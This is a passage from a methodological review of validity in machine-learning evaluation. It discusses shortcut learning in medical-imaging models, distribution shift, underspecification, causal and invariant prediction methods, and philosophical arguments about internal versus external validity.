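Still, the gap has persisted in newer systems. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn from images paired with text, and all but one did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision–recall score.

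### Why a shortcut counts as external

Liao and colleagues discuss the drains under "dataset misalignment", their term for a mismatch between the data in a learning problem and the data in another learning problem or the broader task. They put distribution shift under the same heading and treat both as external. They still distinguish the two, because the main trouble under distribution shift is a failure to extrapolate, as when a pneumonia model is used in a new hospital with different equipment and patients.

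The reason follows from their definitions. The chest X-ray model did well on its own learning problem "by identifying whether a chest drain was present", as they put it, which sidestepped the purpose of the task. A new sample of X-rays from the same collection would contain drains in about the same proportion, and the model would again score about 0.87, so $\hat{R}$ is still a fair estimate of $R_P$. The duplicates in CIFAR-100 are different because they break the condition that test data be independent of the model, so $\hat{R}$ itself is wrong.

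The two camps could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about the role of the statement "this model detects collapsed lungs". Elangovan and colleagues treat it as an explanation of the score, so the study is unsound if the statement is false. Liao and colleagues' scheme treats it as a step from the learning problem to the task, and a study can be sound even if that step is not.

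This reasoning gives a clear rule that is harder to apply than it looks. Liao and colleagues count "label leakage", where an input accidentally gives away the answer, as an internal fault. An example is a bank account number in data for predicting who has an account. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, gives a medical example. The company Epic released a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and one of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe them after diagnosing sepsis.

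An antibiotic prescription and a chest drain reveal the diagnosis in much the same way, since both are treatments that follow it. The main difference is that developers can delete a column of prescriptions from a table more easily than they can remove a tube from an X-ray. That practical difference is an odd basis for deciding whether a failure is internal or external.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem by splitting the original test set, without needing a second hospital. To call the failure external, one has to treat the images without drains as a separate learning problem. Liao and colleagues' definitions allow this, because under them a different set of images with the same metric is a different learning problem. But then almost any uneven performance within a benchmark could count as an external failure, depending on how someone divides the data.

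### Two kinds of transfer

Having put so much under external validity, Liao and colleagues divide it further by what is supposed to carry over.

Algorithm transfer concerns whether an algorithm that beats a baseline on one learning problem also beats a suitable baseline on another. For example, ResNet, a design for image-recognition networks, outperformed the older VGG design on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, so its advantage transferred.

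Learning-problem transfer concerns algorithms in general. Suppose $s_A(m)$ is the score of method $m$ on learning problem A, and $s_B(m)$ is its score on B. Transfer is strong if the two scores are highly correlated across methods:

$$\operatorname{corr}_m\big(s_A(m),\, s_B(m)\big)$$

Liao and colleagues describe three patterns. Progress on A can bring steady progress on B, progress on B that fades, or no progress on B. The made-up scores below illustrate each pattern for four successively better models.

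| Score on A | B, steady transfer | B, fading transfer | B, no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 50 | 53 |
| 70 | 60 | 60 | 51 |
| 80 | 70 | 64 | 54 |
| 90 | 80 | 65 | 52 |

Researchers in the last situation would have to start from scratch on every new problem. Something close to this happened with CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Pretraining on ImageNet improved models' performance on CheXpert, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not tend to do better on CheXpert.

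As a rule of thumb, Liao and colleagues expect more transfer between learning problems that are close together in the hierarchy of tasks, but there are surprising exceptions. Researchers first developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for machine translation and have since applied it to speech, images and reinforcement learning.

In the "steady" column, every model scores 10 points lower on B than on A, yet the correlation is perfect. So a drop in score isn't a failure of transfer in this sense, as long as the models that do better on A also do better on B. Liao and colleagues don't always use this sense, since several of their examples of failure under distribution shift are just drops in accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) accepts conclusions about other image datasets from ImageNet rankings but not from ImageNet scores. A researcher choosing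 between two designs may need only the ranking, while a hospital needs to know how many collapsed lungs the model will miss.

The word "transfer" is ambiguous in another way. To find out whether ResNet's advantage carries over to CIFAR-10, researchers train new models on CIFAR-10. To find out whether a chest X-ray model works at another hospital, they test the trained model as it is. A method can pass the first test and fail the second. The slides for the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) put both tests under external validity, but one kind of student project allows further training on the new data and the other forbids it.

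### Advice and open questions

A follow-up, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022), turns the scheme into advice for benchmark makers. It recommends that they use their knowledge of the field to look for spurious correlations, and that they run the best existing methods on both the new benchmark and older ones. It also recommends trying very simple methods, including ones that ignore part of the input, to check that the problem isn't easy by accident. On some reading-comprehension tests, for example, models could predict the answer surprisingly well without seeing the question.

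Liao, Taori and Schmidt want reviewers to insist that developers of algorithms test on several datasets with several metrics, and limit their claims to what the tests support. They don't expect this to happen unprompted, since developers benefit from making strong claims. In the 2021 review's sample of 103 benchmarking papers from four major conferences, more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

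The 2022 paper also predicts that methods exploiting spurious correlations will show weak algorithm transfer. That is plausible when the correlation is specific to one dataset, but less so for chest drains, which are a common treatment. If X-rays from a second hospital also show drains in most cases of collapsed lung, a model that relies on drains may do well there too. More datasets help only if the spurious correlation doesn't hold in at least one of them.

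Liao, Taori and Schmidt list eight open questions. Several are about measuring similarity. Statistical measures of how far two distributions differ don't capture, for example, that moving from simulation to the real world is usually harder than moving between places. There is also no settled way to say how alike two tasks are, or what makes one learning problem a better stand-in for a task than another. Other questions are about how to measure the difficulty of individual examples, and how the diversity and quality of data affect performance. The last is about pretraining, the initial training on a large general dataset. If two models share the same pretraining, their results on later problems are harder to compare.

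Later work has answered small parts of this list. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) proposes a formal measure of external validity and applies it to the results of 45 language models on a large collaborative benchmark. The measure depends on how many subtasks a study includes and how strictly the researcher defines "similar" results. It can also mislead if most models fail most subtasks, because the models then tie and their rankings agree across subtasks without showing which model is better.

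In medicine, *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared algorithms on randomly generated prediction tasks and on clinically meaningful ones. Conclusions about which algorithm was better largely held across the two kinds of task and across two datasets, though the finding about datasets is preliminary because there were only two. The study still recommends clinically meaningful tasks for deciding whether to deploy a model, which is a different question from which algorithm tends to perform better.

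### Patterns, models and algorithms

*REFORMS*, by Kapoor and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2024), separates these questions more explicitly. Nineteen researchers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences agreed on its 32 items. Kapoor and colleagues cite Liao and colleagues' scheme and likewise mention shortcut learning among the threats to external validity, but they ask what kind of claim is supposed to hold elsewhere and give an example of each kind.

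| Claim about | Example | Question of external validity |
|---|---|---|
| An observed pattern | The median active sender of US political campaign emails in the 2020 election cycle used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them | Is the figure similar in other election cycles? |
| A learned model | A model forecast a city's weekly flu cases to within 7 cases for 83% of estimates | Does it do as well in other years? |
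| A learning algorithm | An algorithm for assigning refugees to places raised their employment by roughly 40–70% in tests on past data | Does this way of assigning people work as well in other periods? |

Robustness to distribution shift, as most machine-learning researchers use the term, is external validity for learned models only. The claim in the refugee study was that governments would do better if they used this kind of algorithm, not that the particular trained model was ready for use.

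Suppose the algorithm learns from past records that refugees with building experience do well in a certain town, because the town is having a construction boom. When the boom ends, the same person in the same town has different prospects, which is concept shift. The trained model still sends builders there, but they don't find work. Any claim that this model would keep improving employment is now false, and so is the claim that builders do well in that town.

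The government then trains the same algorithm on the latest records. The new model sends builders elsewhere, and employment is again higher than under the old way of assigning people. The claim about the algorithm therefore still holds after the shift that made the claim about the model false. It would also have been false if the job market had changed so fast that the records were always out of date.

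An AUC of 0.77 refutes the claim that the trained chest X-ray classifier would reliably find untreated collapsed lungs. Developers could test whether the training method is also at fault by retraining on a collection with many more untreated cases. If the performance gap between patients with and without drains then closed, the method would be sound and the problem would be the original collection of X-rays.

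## The view that failure under shift shows the model learned the wrong thing

Many researchers who study shortcuts and causality argue that a model usually fails on new data because it learned the wrong rule from the old data. On this view, the new data only expose a fault the model already had. Liao and colleagues instead look for the fault in the step from one dataset to another.

This view goes further than Elangovan and colleagues, who count reliance on an email signature as a fault in the model, but not failure on a word missing from its training sample. It is also more about what causes a failure than about which type of validity the failure belongs under. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, treat failure under changed conditions as a problem of external validity but look for the remedy in how the model is fitted.

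### Many rules, one test score

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the argument with a small experiment. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it still classified them by location.

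Geirhos and colleagues argue that the network did generalize, since it applied a rule it had learned to new images, but the rule wasn't the one its designers intended. As with the email signature, the held-out test couldn't reveal this.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In their terms, a training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the daily rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the average length $D$ of an infection in days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of about

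$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.3 per day. An infection rate of 0.5 per day with a five-day illness fits the data, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a ten-day illness. The first pair implies that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 40%. More data from the first weeks can't distinguish between these pairs. Doing so requires later data or a separate measurement of how long the illness lasts.

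D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training images. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated images.

This is good evidence for a cause inside the model. The copies had the same training data, code and test images, so if one did worse than another on pixelated images, the cause must lie in what each had learned. But this explains only the differences between copies. All of them lost a great deal of accuracy on pixelated images, and the random seed can't explain that shared loss.

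D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut scores better than the intended rule on the original data. In those cases, ordinary training favors the shortcut whatever the random seed.

### The COVID-19 X-ray models

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built thousands of AI systems to find the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) suspected that the training data had made the problem too easy.

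COVID-19 images were scarce when the disease was new, so a developer might take all the positive cases from one collection and all the negative cases from another. A model can then get every answer right by recognizing which collection an image came from. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in the University of Washington Allen School's account of the study (2021). Techniques for weakening a spurious correlation don't work when the correlation is perfect, because no training image is an exception to it.

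The developers of the published systems had mostly released instructions rather than trained models, and the same instructions can produce different models. DeGrave and colleagues therefore designed one representative model and varied it slightly to make hundreds of versions, so their audit is mainly evidence about recreations of the published models.

The researchers trained the networks on a collection assembled in the same way as those in the published papers. The networks kept their high performance on images withheld from that collection, but their accuracy fell by half on a second collection, which stood in for new hospitals. The Allen School reports a corresponding drop on outside data for models trained on the second collection instead, even though its images came from a single region and researchers would therefore have expected less confounding.

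A drop of this size doesn't reveal its own cause, so DeGrave and colleagues also investigated what the models had used.

- They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.
- They trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The altered images typically fooled the original models, which suggests that the alterations had changed features the models relied on.
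- They swapped the written text between a positive image and a negative one, and found that the models' performance depended on it.

The text swap is the strongest of these, because it changes one irrelevant feature and leaves the lungs unchanged. Joshi and colleagues ask for this kind of intervention, and Elangovan and colleagues lacked one for BioBERT. But it doesn't show how much of the drop came from text and how much from other differences between the collections. Janizek told Physics World that new architectures had a limited effect, while changing the data or collecting better data had a very sizable one.

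Models for CT scans failed in a similar way. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) trained separate models on datasets from the United States, China and Iran. The models had AUCs of 0.83, 0.99 and 0.87 on their own datasets, but close to 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, on any other dataset.

But a change of hospital doesn't always have this effect. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an X-ray model with an AUC of 0.82 on later images from its own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. The outside datasets had entirely different patients and imaging equipment makers, and the researchers kept the same decision threshold throughout.

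Data quality may explain part of this contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to respond to only one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three have the same names as the outside datasets in the 2022 study. They could still contain other shortcuts.

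### When the first score was the problem

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) shows how a shortcut can make a drop in performance look like a failure to generalize. It describes a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, NIH and MSH. The model's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from both systems together and 0.815 at a third system, in Indiana, so its performance seems to have dropped considerably at the new site.

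Yet the same model's AUC was 0.805 on the MSH images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC is an average over all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. Pairs from the same hospital system averaged 0.805 or 0.733, so pairs with one patient from each system must have averaged more than the combined 0.931.

The likely reason is that pneumonia was much more common in one system's images than in the other's. Recognizing the source of an image then helps to rank patients from different systems, but not patients from the same one. The model ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within either system, so the first figure was the misleading one, as the view predicts.

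Other drops in performance fit the view less well. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs across public X-ray collections. All did well on their own collection and consistently poorly on others. The loss depended more on the pair of collections than on the design. But AUC fell much less than measures that depend on a decision threshold or on how common the disease is. The models usually still detected most sick patients but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. That can happen when a model ranks patients sensibly but its threshold no longer suits the hospital. A new threshold could repair part of such a failure without changing what the model has learned about disease.

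### When a shortcut wins

In Zhao's toy model, the core feature always matched the correct answer. Real features are seldom that reliable. For example, a disease may not show clearly on an X-ray. Suppose instead that the core feature matches the correct answer 80% of the time everywhere, while a shortcut matches it 95% of the time in the training data. Suppose also that the two features err independently and that the two possible answers are equally common.

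A model trained on both features will follow the shortcut whenever the two disagree, because the shortcut is right and the core feature wrong in 19% of training cases (0.95 × 0.20), while the opposite happens in only 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So the core feature never changes the model's answer, and the model gets the same cases right as one that uses only the shortcut.

| Where the models are used | Shortcut model | Core model |
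|---|---|---|
| Training source, held-out cases | 95% | 80% |
| After a large shift, where the shortcut matches 20% | 20% | 80% |
| After a small shift, where the shortcut matches 85% | 85% | 80% |

The view describes the large shift well, because the shortcut model loses 75 points and a model that had learned the core feature would have lost none.

After the small shift, the shortcut model loses 10 points and the core model loses none, but the shortcut model still gets more cases right. A developer who looked only at the size of the drop would choose the less accurate model. The two models are equally accurate at a match rate of 80%. The shortcut model follows the same rule in all three rows, so whether that rule is "the wrong thing" depends on how far the match rate can fall where people will use the model.

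### The causal version of the view

Some statisticians have tried to state in general terms what a model should have learned, starting from the idea that the mechanism producing an outcome tends to stay the same when other conditions change. If smoking causes lung cancer, a model that predicts cancer from smoking should keep working in a new city, while one that predicts it from postcodes may not.

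Bühlmann and Ćevid express this as a minimization problem for a linear model, which predicts $Y$ by multiplying the inputs $X$ by coefficients $\beta$. The causal coefficients $\beta^0$ satisfy

$$\beta^0 = \arg\min_{\beta}\, \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - X\beta)^2\big]$$

for particular classes $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions. In words, take each possible set of coefficients, find the conditions in $\mathcal{P}$ under which it does worst, and choose the set whose worst case is least bad. These coefficients generally don't give the lowest error on the data at hand. If an unrecorded factor influences both $X$ and $Y$, ordinary regression absorbs its influence into the coefficients, and that helps for as long as the factor behaves as before.

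The equation is true only if $\mathcal{P}$ is suitable. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a bolder claim. He calls failure under distribution shift one of three major AI failures that come from "causal blindness", along with fabricated answers and models that exploit a flawed reward. He offers a theorem with three parts:

- The worst-case error of any model that uses spurious features is higher than the error achievable from the causal mechanism.
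- A model that uses exactly the causal features keeps its error at that level, however the environment changes.
- Ordinary training in a single environment will use spurious features if they help there.

The first part is false as stated, as the toy example shows. If there are only two environments, and the shortcut matches 95% of answers in one and 85% in the other, its worst-case error is 15%, lower than the core feature's 20%. The theorem also needs the assumption that the shortcut does worse than the core feature in at least one environment.

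Fokoué's simulations build in that assumption. In one, a shape determines the label, and a color matches the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in the new environment. When $p$ is 0.98, an ordinary model gets nearly 99% right in training and 14% in the new environment, while a model that uses only shape stays near 85% in both.

In another example, the error of an ordinary regression grows about 18-fold when a spurious relation reverses, while the causal model's error hardly changes. But the causal model has an extra input, a cause of the outcome that the ordinary regression has to infer. A developer who had that variable would probably give it to both models.

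### What robust decisions require

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The agent's regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove that if this regret stays small under a wide enough range of shifts, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. When the regret is small, the errors in that model shrink in proportion to it, and with no regret the model is exact.

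The proof uses the points where an agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent chooses whether to treat a patient, and treatment is the better choice under shift A but the worse choice under shift B. Shift A happens with probability $q$ and shift B otherwise. If the best decision switches at $q = 0.3$, the two options are equally good at that point, so the gain from treating under A is 7/3 of the loss from treating under B. By repeating this with many combinations of shifts, Richens and Everitt recover which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes.

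The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must do well under all "local" changes to all the environment's variables, and under random mixtures of such changes. A local change might fix a variable at one value or raise it by a constant, without regard to the other variables.
- It must do so without retraining. The proof lets the agent know what has changed, which makes its job easier.
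- The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. That covers classifying an image but not driving a car.
- At least some shifts must change which policy is best.
- The result covers "almost all" environments, leaving out finely balanced ones in which a variable matters but never affects the expected payoff.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. The doctor can't relearn medicine there by trying random decisions, so must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. They conclude that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

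They also prove the reverse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions under known shifts. So if an agent does badly after a shift it knows about, it either lacks the causal knowledge or doesn't use it. But an agent that doesn't know about the shift may have an accurate causal model and still choose badly. For example, a doctor who knows exactly how the sign described earlier relates to the disease will misjudge patients after moving to a town without knowing that the disease is ten times rarer there.

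### Causal predictors on real data

If failures under shift come from non-causal features, removing those features should reduce the failures. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, such as regions or groups of people, so they could train a model in one domain and test it in another.

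For each task, they picked out the features that plausibly influence the outcome (the causal features), then compared models trained on those features with models trained on all available features. On all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were more accurate in both the original domain and the new one. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy in the new domain. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

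Nastl and Hardt had to judge which features are causes, and they could have misclassified some. They checked how far such mistakes would affect the results, and the findings held. A larger limitation is that a survey or a medical record rarely contains every cause of an outcome, so the experiment tests models restricted to the recorded causes, not models given every cause.

Another way to use causality is to let an algorithm find the stable features. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed the best-known method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), in 2019, and Fokoué recommends it as the remedy for distribution shift. IRM needs training data from several environments. It looks for a representation $\phi$ of the input and a single classifier $w$ that minimize the total error

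$$\sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi)$$

on condition that $w$ is also the best classifier on top of $\phi$ in each environment $e$ separately.

Suppose a shortcut matches the answer 95% of the time at one training hospital and 75% at another, while the core feature matches 80% at both. A classifier that uses the shortcut should be 95% confident at the first hospital and 75% confident at the second. No single confidence level is correct at both, so IRM should discard the shortcut and keep the core feature. But if the shortcut matches 95% of the time at both hospitals, IRM won't reject it, because IRM can only detect shortcuts whose reliability varies among the training environments.

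Two of IRM's four developers then ran a comparison that turned out badly for IRM. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images, each with several domains such as photographs and sketches. One was ordinary training, which just minimizes the average error. The rest, including IRM, were designed to help with new domains or to protect against weak performance in some domains. For each collection, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They gave every algorithm the same number of attempts at finding good settings and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

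Ordinary training achieved state-of-the-art results on all seven collections. On the four compared directly with earlier work, it also beat the best published result, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on a collection called PACS. This is weak evidence about the algorithms, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies. The comparison among the nine algorithms is more informative because the networks and tuning were the same.

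They also identify a reason earlier results had looked better. Every algorithm has settings, and a developer who has no data from the new domain must choose them using other data. Many papers didn't explain how they chose settings, so some may have used data from the test domain. IRM, for example, has a setting for how strongly to penalize unstable features. In the toy example, a developer who chose this setting by accuracy on held-out training cases would turn the penalty down, because the shortcut improves accuracy on those cases.

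The comparison counts less against IRM than it first appears to, because in six of the seven collections a new domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. Only Colored MNIST, an artificial set of tinted digits, was built so that the domain affects that relation. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites a similar argument by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that many benchmarks favor ordinary training because their shifts leave the useful spurious correlations intact. A developer can't assume that such correlations will hold at a new hospital.

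### When to keep a spurious feature

Zuo and Wang explain why models restricted to causes often perform worse than models without that restriction. When some causes are missing from the data, other features can stand in for them. A laboratory measurement, for instance, may reflect a bodily condition that no one can observe directly. The measurement doesn't cause the patient's outcome, but leaving it out of the model discards information about that condition.

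Their main example has an outcome $Y$ with two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but only $C_2$ is recorded. Another feature, $X$, does not cause $Y$ but carries information about the hidden cause $C_1$. The outcome is the sum of the two causes plus random noise, and $X$ is $C_1$ minus $C_2$ plus its own noise. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from $C_2$ alone is $C_2$ itself, which leaves $C_1$ and the noise in $Y$ unexplained, so the mean squared error is 2. Adding $X$ changes the best prediction to $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5X$ and lowers the error to 1.5.

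Now suppose that a developer fits both models under these conditions and then uses them unchanged after a shift of size $\delta$.

| Shift | Error using $C_2$ only | Error using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| $X$ becomes noisier (added variance $\delta^2$) | 2 | $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ |
| The average of $C_1$ rises by $\delta$ | $2 + \delta^2$ | $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ |

If $X$ becomes noisier, perhaps because a laboratory buys worse equipment, the causal model is unaffected and the model that uses $X$ gets worse. The causal model still has the larger error until $\delta$ reaches about 1.4. If the hidden cause changes instead, the causal model's error grows more, because none of its inputs reflect the change. With $\delta = 4$, its error is 18, compared with 5.5 for the model that uses the "spurious" feature. In Zuo and Wang's simulations, where the training data also included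 shifted environments, $X$ likewise helped while its link to the hidden cause was stable and hurt when they disturbed $X$ enough.

The causal model does badly in the last row even though the mechanism that produces $Y$ hasn't changed. The relation between $Y$ and the *recorded* causes has changed, because one cause is missing from the record. Fokoué's guarantee for causal features doesn't apply in this case.

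Zuo and Wang propose deciding case by case which features to keep. Their method calculates summaries, such as variances and correlations, of the inputs from the new environment, which don't need correct answers attached. It then chooses features using a rule learned from earlier environments. For instance, if $X$ varies much more than usual, the rule may be to drop it. The method did better than fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, although the gain was small in the one about income in census data.

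They also prove that the method can't always work. Suppose the average of $X$ rises by 4. Dropping $X$ would be a serious mistake if the hidden cause rose, and so would keeping it if someone had recalibrated the instrument that measures $X$. The recorded inputs are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires correct answers from the new environment or someone who knows about the instrument.

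### How the theorem and the experiments fit together

Richens and Everitt's theorem and Nastl and Hardt's results don't conflict, because they concern different conditions. The theorem covers an agent that does well under every local change to every variable, including changes that break any correlation it might have relied on. Each of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks involved a few changes that happened to occur between places or groups of people. Many correlations survive such changes, at least in part, as the shortcut did after the small shift in the toy example.

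"Causal" also means different things in the two papers. Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent must have a causal *model*, which describes how all the relevant variables affect one another. Nastl and Hardt tested models whose *inputs* were limited to causes. A doctor with an excellent causal model of pneumonia still diagnoses it from its effects, such as a cough and a shadow on the X-ray. Every sign of pneumonia in an X-ray is an effect of the disease, so a diagnostic model limited to causes would have nothing to use. The useful distinction there is between a shadow, which the disease produces, and a text marker, which a technician adds.

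So both sets of results can be right. A developer who expects moderate shifts and has incomplete data will often do best by using every feature. One who needs a guarantee against arbitrary changes must have causal knowledge, and will probably lose some accuracy in ordinary conditions.

The view is well supported in some cases but weak as a general rule. For the COVID-19 models, DeGrave and colleagues showed by intervening on the images that text markers affected the diagnosis, which would be undesirable in any hospital. For the satellite images of Africa, Koh and colleagues showed that the shift reduced accuracy, but not that the classifier had relied on something irrelevant to land use. It may have learned sensible rules from buildings that later changed. Its training images could not have shown those changes, so failing to anticipate them would not mean it had learned the wrong thing.

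Even a known shortcut can be hard to judge. DeGrave describes a model that infers from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and treats that as evidence of COVID-19. He told the Allen School that such a shortcut "is not wrong per se", since the disease was more common in older patients, but that it could lead to an inappropriate diagnosis. Using age could make the model more accurate in a hospital that treats people of all ages, but in a nursing home age would hardly help to tell infected residents from healthy ones, and the model might flag nearly everyone.

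## The view that validity belongs to claims, not to failures

Some philosophers and methodologists think that a failure has no type until someone says which claim it counts against, unlike the views described so far, which all sort failures into types. When a model does badly at a new hospital, the result may refute a prediction about that hospital or an explanation of the model's earlier score, without showing that the score itself was wrong. Shadish and colleagues prepared the way for this position by treating validity as a property of inferences.

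Several of these writers also reject the rule that internal validity must come first. In a standard statement of the rule from 2003, the philosopher Francesco Guala wrote that it makes little sense to ask whether a result holds outside an experiment before being confident that it holds inside.

### Starting from the target

Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that talk of internal and external validity encourages poor reasoning because it turns one question into two. For example, researchers who want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people first establish that it causes cancer in laboratory rats, and then try to extend the finding to people. Reiss thinks they should start with the claim about people and ask what evidence they would need for it.

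He puts a price on the detour. Suppose the best direct study of people would make the claim probable to degree $p$. A study of rats would establish the matching claim about rats with probability $q$, and that claim carries over to people with probability $r$. The detour is worth taking only if

$$rq > p$$

If $r$ is 0.85 and $p$ is 0.7, then $q$ must be above about 0.82.

This condition is too strict because $rq$ covers only the case where the chemical causes cancer in both rats and people. The chemical might be harmless to rats and still harm people. Suppose $q$ is 0.8, and the chemical would have a 30% chance of harming people even if it didn't harm rats. The detour then gives a probability of 0.68 + 0.06 = 0.74, which is above 0.7 even though $rq$ is only 0.68. Researchers can also combine both kinds of evidence. Reiss is still right that each step adds uncertainty.

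One of Reiss's examples is the industrial chemical vinyl chloride. Rats and mice exposed to it developed angiosarcoma of the liver, and researchers later found the same cancer in exposed people. The cancer is so rare that hardly anything else could explain the link. The human data supported the claim about humans, while the animal results had shown researchers which cancer to look for. Reiss concedes that animal results sometimes do more than this, since the International Agency for Research on Cancer can use them to raise a chemical from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic, but he found such upgrades to be very rare.

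His advice suits AI better than toxicology, because running a model on stored X-rays harms no one. A hospital considering a model can test it on its own recent patients. A test on 100 local cases is much less precise than a published test on thousands, but the published test does not measure Zhao's remainder, the change in error from moving to a new source. If that change could be large, as it was for the satellite images, the small local test is the better guide.

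Defenders of the priority rule can answer that the local test must itself be sound. It would reveal little if the hospital's images had been in the training data, or if its doctors had copied their diagnoses from the model. Similarly, contaminated feed, rather than vinyl chloride, could have caused the rats' cancer. Reiss shows that researchers needn't establish a result about a stand-in first, but not that they can rely on a study without checking it.

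### Using outside knowledge to judge an experiment

In *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity*, Persson and Wallin (2012) argue that researchers often can't judge what happened inside an experiment without knowing about the world outside it. They give three reasons.

Their first reason is that a result may be an artefact of the experiment. Psychologists used to ask people questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and how sure they were on a scale from 50% to 100%. People were more confident than they were accurate. But the effect disappeared when researchers drew the questions at random from a representative set, which suggests that the original questions had been unusually hard. The scale can also produce this effect. Someone who is only guessing will be right half the time but can't report less than 50% confidence, so if their reports vary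 at all, they will average above 50% and the person will look overconfident. Researchers had to know what questions people normally face to discover that the original ones were unusually hard.

The next reason is that, in the traditions of Hume, Kant and Mill, saying that A caused B implies something about other cases of A. If the relation fails elsewhere under the same conditions, it wasn't causal in the experiment either. On this view, researchers can't establish a cause within an experiment before asking whether it holds elsewhere.

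Finally, the way an experiment measures a mechanism can change the mechanism. When people judge the size of a stimulus, their answers depend on the range of stimuli they have seen or expect to see. An experimenter who shows an unusual range will get a consistent relation between actual and perceived size, but may be wrong about how perception produces it.

Persson and Wallin (2015), in *The (misconceived) distinction between internal and external validity*, keep the points about artefacts and causes and also question whether researchers must trade one kind of validity for the other. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, discuss the seeming oddity of calling internal validity both a precondition of external validity and its rival. Both can be true, though, if an experiment needs some minimum of control to be worth generalizing, and control beyond that minimum makes the experiment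 less like ordinary life.

The best reply to Persson and Wallin comes from Campbell's later work. In 1986 he proposed renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity". It covered only whether a whole treatment package made a difference at one place and time, without identifying the part responsible. The overconfidence experiments were internally valid in that narrow sense, as Persson and Wallin accept, because the questions did produce overconfident answers. Their objection succeeds against Guala's stronger sense, which requires the experimenter to have understood the main causes at work.

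The psychologist Lee Cronbach complained in 1982 that the narrow sense made internal validity "a property of trivial, past-tense, and local statements". Persson and Wallin answer that such statements are still useful, because any general claim must also hold in the cases they describe.

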